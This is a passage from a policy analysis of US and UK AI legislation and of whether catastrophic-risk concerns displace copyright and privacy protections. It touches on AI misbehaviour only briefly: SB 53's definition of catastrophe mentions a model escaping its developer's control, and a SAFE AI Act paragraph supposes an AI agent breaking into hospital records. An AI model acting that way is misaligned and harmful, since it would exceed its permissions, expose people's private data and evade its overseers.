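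Opposition also mattered, though AB 2013 had opponents too. The Assembly passed it 56 to 8 in May 2024, but KQED reported that nearly every lobbying group for the major technology companies opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer's choice of data was itself a trade secret. Insurers and bankers also opposed the bill, presumably because the early version covered almost any kind of AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Data Transparency Bill Passed in California* (2024) reports that Irwin's bill was narrowed to generative AI on 20 August. A week later it passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 75 to 0, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. SB 1047 had passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May, but Engadget's *Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the August Assembly vote as 41 to 9.

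The AB 2013 file contains one example of a company citing safety as a reason not to disclose its training data. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it gave "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for not describing the data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this alongside a newspaper columnist's accusation that companies were using "speculative fears" to avoid awkward questions. Companies would be expected to behave this way if the distraction argument is right. Citing safety didn't work in this case, since the committee quoted OpenAI to explain why a law was needed.

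### SB 53 and its definition of catastrophe

After the veto Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. Newsom signed it that September. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

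- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escaped the control of its developer or user

SB 53's threshold of fifty deaths is low compared with the pandemics people usually have in mind. At $10 million a life, fifty deaths come to $500 million, half the $1 billion threshold for property damage. The definition also covers only certain kinds of conduct by a model. Unlicensed training is conduct by the company that makes the model, so no amount of it could count as a catastrophe under SB 53, even though Anthropic's copyright settlement was well above $1 billion.

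SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a built-in way to shut a model down. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the technology industry. The trade was therefore between safety advocates and developers, and authors and privacy campaigners don't appear to have gained or lost anything by it.

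Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 also casts doubt on his stated reasons for the veto. SB 53 still applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it leaves much the same gap for small, specialised models that he had said created a false sense of security. His objection to a size threshold may have been sincere, but it can't have been decisive by itself. The two bills differed most in how much they required of developers.

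### AB 412 and the right to ask

AB 2013 left copyright owners unable to find out whether a company had used a particular work. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1008, tried to fix that with AB 412. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) explains why the bill matters most to lesser-known artists. An artist who sues over a picture that resembles hers has to show that the other side copied her work or at least had access to it. A famous illustrator can point out that her work is widely available, but an obscure one may have to file an expensive lawsuit just to learn whether the resemblance is a coincidence.

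Under the bill, a copyright owner could send a developer the registration numbers of her works. Within 30 days, the developer would have to search its datasets, including for cropped or reformatted copies, and send her a list of what it found. If it didn't, she could sue for $1,000 for each day of delay or for her actual losses, whichever was greater. A late amendment gave developers another 30 days to comply before she could sue. The bill did not require developers to pay or get permission for training. It covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office (and some old sound recordings), so it would have excluded many of the people the Anthropic settlement also excluded.

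Mullin (2026) argued for EFF in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that complying with the bill is practically impossible. This worry is reasonable for billions of web pages, which rarely come with registration numbers, but much less convincing for books. Anthropic had records of what it trained on, and software can already compare a known text or picture with a large collection.

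The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 to 16 in May 2025. Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, the second by 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, which is supposed to review costs to the state, although according to its text the bill didn't need fiscal committee review. The committee held the bill on 13 August, according to the status line on the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). The session ended on 31 August without a vote in the full Senate.

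The committee did not have to give a reason, so nobody outside it can be sure why the bill died. The opponents did not mention catastrophic risk in their written case. They said the bill would expose proprietary information, burden small companies and interfere while the courts were still deciding the main questions, and that AB 2013 had made it unnecessary. That last argument is poor, because AB 412 would have let copyright owners ask a question that AB 2013 leaves unanswered. But it means the clearest rival to this copyright bill was an earlier, weaker law on the same subject.

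The legislature also continued to address present harms, passing dozens of bills on AI and privacy in 2026. Privacy campaigners did fairly well that year, though copyright owners lost. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes new laws on children's use of chatbots, data brokers and AI audits, and one that lets people ask a business to delete information it has collected about them, not just information it has collected from them.

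### Light bills and heavy bills

| Bill | Concern | Main demand on developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | Prevent critical harm or face liability | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| AB 2013 | Training data | Publish a summary | Signed, September 2024 |
| AB 1008 | Personal data | Apply existing privacy rights to AI systems | Signed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Signed, September 2025 |
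| AB 412 | Copyright | Search for each owner's works on request | Held in committee, August 2026 |

How much a bill required of developers predicts its outcome better than whether it addressed a present harm or a catastrophic risk. Cost to the state is a worse predictor, because SB 53 passed despite having a fiscal effect, while AB 412 did not pass even though staff had marked it as having none.

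Five bills are a small sample, and it is easy to find a pattern in them afterwards. At least one law, SB 947, is a good counterexample. Newsom signed it in 2026, and it stops employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. It restricts what businesses can do rather than only requiring them to publish information, and the Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. But the state's main labour federation sponsored it, so a demanding bill may become law if it has a strong enough ally.

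### Who lobbied for what

| | SB 1047 | AB 2013 | AB 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors' union SAG-AFTRA | For | For | Co-sponsor |
| Other artists and writers | Many film and television actors for | Concept Art Association for | Concept Art Association and voice actors co-sponsors; Writers Guild of America West for |
| AI developers | OpenAI against; Anthropic wanted changes; Microsoft took no position | Against, through trade groups | Against, through trade groups |
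| Investors and start-ups | Y Combinator and more than 130 founders against | None on the committee's list | Start-up groups against |
| Safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice for | Several defended it in court in 2026 | None on the committee's list |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Against | Against | Against |

SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, AB 2013 and two bills on digital replicas of performers. Newsom had just signed the replica bills when actors wrote to him about SB 1047, and they thanked him for those before asking him to protect everyone else too. Actors have as much reason as anyone to care about present harms from AI, and they did not treat a bill about catastrophe as a distraction from their own problems. In the same month, the union was also among those urging Newsom to sign AB 2013 (Transparency Coalition, 2024).

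The Chamber of Commerce opposed all three bills. CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have stifled innovation, and its arguments against the other two were also about burdens on business. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the Statement on AI Risk, also opposed SB 1047. If developers were using catastrophic risk to keep legislators away from copyright, they and their allies in Sacramento should have been friendlier to the safety bill.

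LAist reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, did not. AB 412 divided people who usually criticise technology companies. EFF, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge joined the Chamber in opposing it, for much the same reasons EFF gives for leaving copyright law unchanged.

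The film studios appear on neither of the committee's lists on AB 412. They own some of the most valuable copyrights, but they also want to use AI, and a studio that trained a model on other people's work might have to answer requests itself. The business coalition admitted that copyright laws affected its members in different ways. AB 412 therefore depended on support from unions and individual artists, who have more public sympathy than the studios but less money.

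### xAI's suit and the safety groups' reply

AB 2013's first deadline was 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argued that the state was taking its property and was violating its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information.

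In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He considered xAI's property claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but to block a law at that stage a company normally has to show that it is likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law applies to xAI in the meantime.

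Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, so his record in California resembles xAI's choice in Europe to sign the code's safety chapter and refuse the copyright one. Both examples involve the same company, so they are weak evidence about developers in general.

Harrow and Rashkovich (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, defended AB 2013 on behalf of a coalition that included the National Association of Voice Actors, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Encode, formerly Encode Justice. The coalition also included the Secure AI Project, which works on severe harm from advanced AI, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of it. The brief compared the law to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply a lenient test, under which a government can make a business disclose plain facts about its product if this isn't unduly burdensome.

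Safety groups had their own reasons to join. SB 53 also requires companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. If the court decides that requiring a short description of training data violates a company's freedom of speech, developers could use the same reasoning against safety frameworks, which are harder to describe as plain facts because they contain much more opinion. Voice actors and people worried about bioweapons therefore need the same ruling.

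### New York and Illinois

Safety laws seem to have spread between states faster than training-data laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and requires annual independent audits from 2028, restoring part of what California dropped. Other states have not copied AB 2013 to the same extent. This may partly reflect greater interest in catastrophic risk, but states also have less room to act on copyright. Federal law bars them from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and critics objected that even AB 412, which only let copyright owners ask a question, intruded on Congress's authority. Other legislatures might also prefer to wait for the outcome of xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 before copying it.

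## Congress: who gains and who loses from overriding state law

When Congress regulates a subject, it can also forbid the states to regulate it. Lawyers call this preemption, and AI companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. A broad preemption clause threatens every state AI law, including California's laws on training data and catastrophic risk. Its supporters can win over opponents one group at a time by exempting the laws each group cares about most. Any deal in Washington that trades protections against present harms for protections against catastrophic risk, or the reverse, will most likely be made in negotiations over such a clause.

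### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The bill put no federal rules in their place. California could not have enforced its training-data law or a successor to SB 1047 until 2035.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get round the rule by rewriting the clause so that states had to observe the moratorium to get money from a federal broadband programme.

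The opponents had little else in common. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's 2024 law against imitating a performer's voice without permission. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on sexual deepfakes and add new ones on chatbots. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also objected. People worried about catastrophe were relying on the states because Congress had passed nothing on the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlighted bills in California, New York and Michigan that would have made major developers publish safety protocols. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a ten-year moratorium was too blunt. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

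On 29 June Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. A singer in Nashville could still have sued over a cloned voice, but a novelist in California would have had no training-data summaries, and no state could have enforced a law about AI-assisted bioweapons.

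The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and almost any useful law burdens somebody. Critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to attack the laws the compromise was meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal after a day, saying the clause could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

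The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. It might well have passed if its exemption for children and performers had been better drafted. Novelists and people worried about bioweapons, who had no senator in Blackburn's position to bargain for them, would have lost their state laws.

That autumn, Republican leaders considered reviving the moratorium in the annual defence bill. In a letter of 26 November, published by the office of Rep. Matsui (2025), members of Congress told the leaders of both houses that they strongly opposed this, and the final bill left it out. In December, President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which also defended California's training-data law, has contested every federal attempt at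 preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Leaving fair use to the courts

The White House published recommendations to Congress in March 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) quotes the passage on copyright. The administration believed that training on copyrighted material does not violate copyright law, but acknowledged that others disagree and supported "allowing the Courts to resolve this issue". It asked Congress not to affect the courts' decision on fair use. It said Congress could still consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, and could protect people from unauthorised copies of their voice or likeness.

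The framework also envisaged a federal law that would override many state laws. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend notes that it would explicitly preserve state criminal laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Children and performers therefore did relatively well, as they had in the Blackburn-Cruz compromise.

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the copyright cases against OpenAI in Manhattan, arguing that training language models on copyrighted texts is fair use. Such statements let the government give its views in lawsuits to which it is not a party. The department said that AI will be critical to national security and that market dilution, the theory Judge Chhabria favoured in the Meta case, is "deeply flawed" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It also argued that requiring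 companies to pay for licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

Read literally, the framework and the brief are consistent, because a government can think that judges should decide a question and still give them its own view. The administration had stated its opinion in March, and the judge doesn't have to agree with it. The framework's request to Congress covers laws favoring either side, so it would also stop Congress from declaring all training lawful.

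The reasoning behind the two positions is harder to reconcile. In March the administration wanted Congress to avoid influencing the courts, but six months later it tried to influence the courts itself. Its arguments about national security and foreign competition are also ones that legislatures usually weigh. None of the four fair-use factors covers whether American companies are keeping up with foreign ones, so if that matters most, it is a reason to let Congress decide.

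The brief also weakens the framework's main offer to copyright owners. Permission to negotiate as a group is of little use if a developer can use the books without paying. A developer might still pay for an archive that isn't online, or to avoid the expense of a lawsuit, but the owners would have much less bargaining power.

The administration's position leaves authors some protection. Sag (2026), who thinks the Justice Department mostly got the law right, explains in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department wants courts to judge training separately from a model's later output. If ChatGPT reproduced most of a novel, the novelist could still sue over that output.

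The department cited national security to argue against constraining developers, whereas people worried about catastrophe want to constrain them. So the brief is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe pushes copyright aside. It is better evidence that authors and safety campaigners face the same objection, that regulation would help America's competitors.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The draft would create new federal duties on catastrophic risk and, for three years, bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

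The federal duties resembled those in California's SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold, but the draft also required outside audits. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. Each developer would also have had to hire an organisation licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to judge whether the developer was reducing the risk enough. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which had been getting $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

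Whether the bar applied to a state training-data law depended on whether the law was specific to AI, whether it regulated a model's development or its later use, and whether it belonged to a general field of law that the draft protected, such as copyright or consumer privacy. AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, is plainly specific to AI, and it concerns what a company did before releasing a model. California could have argued that the law applies only when a company offers a system to the public, and that the draft let states regulate the "offering" of AI systems. But Trahan's office named AB 2013 as a law that the draft would preempt, so the sponsors' intention was clear.

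Her office's reason was that AB 2013 applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The office proposed focusing transparency requirements on frontier developers instead. That answer is inadequate because the duties it listed were about catastrophic risk and did not require those developers to describe their training data to the federal government or the public. Authors would have lost a weak state law without a federal replacement.

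The bar would also have given xAI the suspension of AB 2013 that a judge had refused it in March. The draft would probably also have barred AB 412, a bill still before California's Senate that June, which would have let copyright owners ask about particular works.

Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The table compares its effects with those of the June draft:

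| State measure | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summaries (AB 2013) | Barred | Allowed |
| Searches for an owner's works on request (AB 412) | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
| General consumer privacy laws | Allowed | Allowed |
| Laws on the use of someone's voice or likeness | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports (SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315) | Replaced by federal duties | Replaced by federal duties |

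### Who wanted the trade

The June draft is the clearest example in American policy of giving up a measure on training data in a bill that regulates catastrophic risk, because a sponsor's own document names the law it would override. Many safety campaigners opposed the draft, so it does not show that they traded away that law for federal rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, objected in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the draft bill would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the bill's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that this did not justify stopping the states. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should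 Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused the sponsors of trading away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This was partly an exaggeration. The draft protected general civil rights and privacy laws, and states could still have regulated how businesses use AI. But the line between development and use isn't always clear. If a state required a company to test a chatbot on conversations with distressed teenagers before releasing it, the company could have argued that the requirement regulated development.

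The technology industry wanted preemption most, but even industry groups disliked parts of the draft. Developers would get uniform rules in exchange for accepting federal safety duties. Authors were not part of this trade, and AB 2013 figured in it only as one of the obstacles to uniform rules.

### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

The July bill dealt with most of these complaints. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it barred states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas it regulated itself: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It did not override states' general laws, laws protecting minors or rules on the use of AI. AB 2013 concerns training data, so it would have survived. In a later release, Trahan's office said that Public Knowledge, which had criticised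 the June draft, now supported the bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

After this change, only people worried about catastrophe still stood to lose state laws, and they would have gained a stronger federal law in return. The Secretary of Commerce could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time, and a company that disobeyed would have faced fines of up to $10 million a day. No state had a similar power. Authors would have kept a modest state law, and neither group would have gained at the other's expense.

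Safety campaigners also wanted to keep the state laws. On 16 September a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they demanded binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards," they wrote. They listed children's chatbots among other issues that deserved attention, but did not mention copyright or data protection. Their demand to preserve state laws still benefits authors who rely on AB 2013.

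By early December all three leading bills on frontier AI met that demand. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, since nineteen months earlier the House had voted to suspend most state AI laws for a decade without a federal replacement.

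The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow, though most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

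Preemption also seems to affect who will support a bill. Obernolte led the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which overrode some state laws, but he has not formally joined the revised version, which doesn't. Trahan says they are still talking. But some Republicans value state laws for their own sake. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor, praised it for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

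Hashim and colleagues do not discuss copyright or privacy in their comparison, which is unsurprising because the bills concern dangerous models. The three bills would probably help writers mainly by leaving AB 2013 in force. The SAFE AI Act might do a little more for privacy, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That could cover an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's records, and perhaps a chatbot that reveals someone's illness. It would not cover training on a novel, because the company does the copying and does it on purpose.

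Government evaluators could also worsen the conflict over users' records, because people who tolerate a company keeping their conversations may object to a federal official reading them.

### The copyright and data bills

Congress has had separate bills on copyright and personal data since the summer of 2025. On 16 July, two weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI companies' use of copyrighted works. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the country's history. The novelist David Baldacci said seeing an AI system produce storylines like his felt as if everything he had ever created had been stolen.

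The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work. An owner who believed in good faith that a company had trained on her book could subpoena the relevant records without first filing a lawsuit. If the company refused to comply, a court could presume that it had copied the book. The bill resembles California's AB 412, but as a federal law it can't intrude on Congress's authority over copyright. Its Senate sponsors are Democrats Peter Welch and Schiff and Republicans Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House in January 2026, with support from SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild.

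The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes further. It would let people sue a company that trains AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without their express consent. The bill covers unregistered works too, so it would help many of the writers and photographers whom the Anthropic settlement left out. It is unusual in treating these two present harms as one wrong.

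With her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, Blackburn is seeking the bargain she could not get in 2025, a single national rulebook that includes protections for children and creators. The draft would impose liability for training on copyrighted material and regulate deepfakes and voice clones. The Recording Industry Association of America endorsed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026). Record companies may find a national rulebook attractive if it includes a right to be paid, which no state can give them. But the draft conflicts with the White House's request that Congress leave fair use alone.

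| Bill | What copyright owners could gain | What people could gain for their personal data |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | State disclosure laws stay in force | State privacy laws stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | The same | The same |
| SAFE AI Act | The same | The same, and perhaps damages for some leaks |
| TRAIN Act | Access to training records | Nothing directly |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | A right to sue over training without consent | A right to sue over training without consent |
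| Blackburn's draft | Liability for unlicensed training | Protection against deepfakes and voice clones |

None of the six is law, and two, the SAFE AI Act and Blackburn's bill, are still discussion drafts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Catastrophic risk has drawn more new bills and attention than copyright, but this has not led to more federal statutes.

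### After the developers' warnings

In the second half of 2026, AI companies began asking the government to slow them down. In July, a large group of their employees asked the government, in a signed statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

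The warnings affected Congress. One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own, and the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and that Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these to advance. Interest had already been growing for months. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the White House began to take AI's risks to national security more seriously.

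The best evidence that copyright suffered comes from the senators who sponsored copyright bills. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. This was presumably the safety bill that Stanciuc mentions, not their bill on copyright and personal data. Schiff, a sponsor of the TRAIN Act, responded to the warnings with *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), in which he asked for independent monitors inside AI companies, and then introduced the MONITOR Act. Senators can't demand an urgent vote on every bill they sponsor, and if Hawley and Blumenthal could make only one such request that month, they used it on safety.

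But their copyright bills had already stalled. The TRAIN Act had been before the Senate for more than a year when Amodei called for a slowdown. The pending lawsuits gave cautious members a reason to wait, and the White House had asked Congress in March to keep out of fair use. The bills would have faced these obstacles in September even if no AI executive had spoken out.

Separate committees also make direct competition less likely. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology, while copyright belongs to the Judiciary Committee, so a hearing on loss of control need not take time from copyright. The two subjects would compete for floor time, but neither has reached the floor. On one day in October, a House Democrat published a draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee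 set out a plan for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Warning of catastrophe did not always make the companies better allies for safety campaigners either. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. Critics could reasonably cite this as evidence that companies talk about catastrophe to get the regulation they prefer, though it is weaker evidence that they do so to avoid paying authors.

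### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the AI issues that candidates raised. Of these, only job losses give copyright campaigners an obvious chance to make their case.

Giella thinks that bipartisan interest in regulating AI might also lead Congress to deal with copyright. This is possible, since a long AI bill has room for a short clause on training data. A November report by Congress's researchers left open whether Congress should legislate or keep letting the courts decide. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the Trump administration prefers light regulation and that the president can veto anything heavier. A veto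 is a more serious threat to copyright legislation than to safety legislation. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the administration already handles new models, whereas a bill requiring licences would contradict what the Justice Department has just told a court.

The TRAIN Act would be easier for the administration to accept because it would let an author find out whether a company copied her book but leave judges to decide whether the copying was fair use. Authors want the bill, and companies would dislike it, because more authors would learn that they have a case.

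The industry hasn't given up on preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for a single national rulebook at the end of November, after losing fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut. If the president won't sign a safety law without some preemption, Democrats will have to decide which state laws to give up. They would lose little by giving up SB 53 because a federal safety law would replace it. Giving up AB 2013 would be a real loss unless the same bill included something like the TRAIN Act, but AB 2013 has few defenders in Congress, and Trahan was willing to give it up in June.

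## The United Kingdom: copyright law as a reason not to legislate on safety

The Labour government that took office in Britain in July 2024 promised to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and to settle the dispute between AI developers and the creative industries over training on copyrighted work. By early December 2026 it had done neither. That autumn its AI minister cited copyright law as a reason Britain did not need a law on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

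Complaints that British ministers think too much about catastrophe predate this government. In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, a House of Lords committee said the Conservative government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL). The committee wanted more work on near-term security and social risks, but it also wanted Britain to pursue AI's opportunities, so it only partly agreed with campaigners who argue that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms.

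### An exception with an opt-out

A company that wants to train a commercial model in Britain on a novel needs the copyright owner's permission. British law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. It has no general fair use doctrine, just a list of permitted purposes such as criticism and news reporting.

In December 2024 the government consulted on changing copyright law. It preferred an exception that would let companies copy works for commercial training if they had lawful access and the owner had not opted out. Developers would also have had to be more open about their training data. The proposal was close to the EU's rule, but British owners would have had to opt out to keep a right they already had.

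Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had hoped the opt-out would bring the two sides together. In May 2025 he told MPs, "I now accept that that is not the case." A colleague quoted him in the Commons on 3 June, in a debate republished by Westminster Brief.

### The Lords and the data bill

By then the dispute had spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with data sharing, digital government and data protection. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment requiring AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on. The Lords passed it on 12 May 2025 by 272 votes to 125, according to the DPO Centre. The Commons rejected it, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses for about five weeks.

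The Lords repeatedly changed their amendment. One version would have required ministers to draft regulations within six months of publishing a report on copyright and AI. The House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records that the Commons rejected this version on 22 May because it "would involve charges on public funds". By convention, the Lords don't insist on an amendment rejected on those grounds, though they can send back a different one. The next version called for a ministerial statement, which the Commons rejected as unnecessary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025).

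Ministers mainly argued that this was the wrong bill. One said on 3 June that the bill "was never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright". A week later, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament, a minister compared copyright to a jigsaw and said he didn't want to put one piece into this bill when a proper compromise would need all of them.

The Lords gave way on 11 June. In return, the government offered them an update within six months and a parliamentary working group, according to Westminster Brief. The Act placed no duty on AI developers. It gave ministers nine months to assess the economic effects and report on how developers use copyright works, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

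The dispute used up legislative time, but the bill it delayed was the data bill. A minister told the Lords on 2 June that AI and copyright was the "single remaining issue", according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The two houses had therefore already settled the rest of the bill, including a change that loosened the limits on decisions made entirely by software, such as refusing someone a loan. If copyright crowded out any other issue in those five weeks, it was more likely privacy than catastrophic risks such as pandemics.

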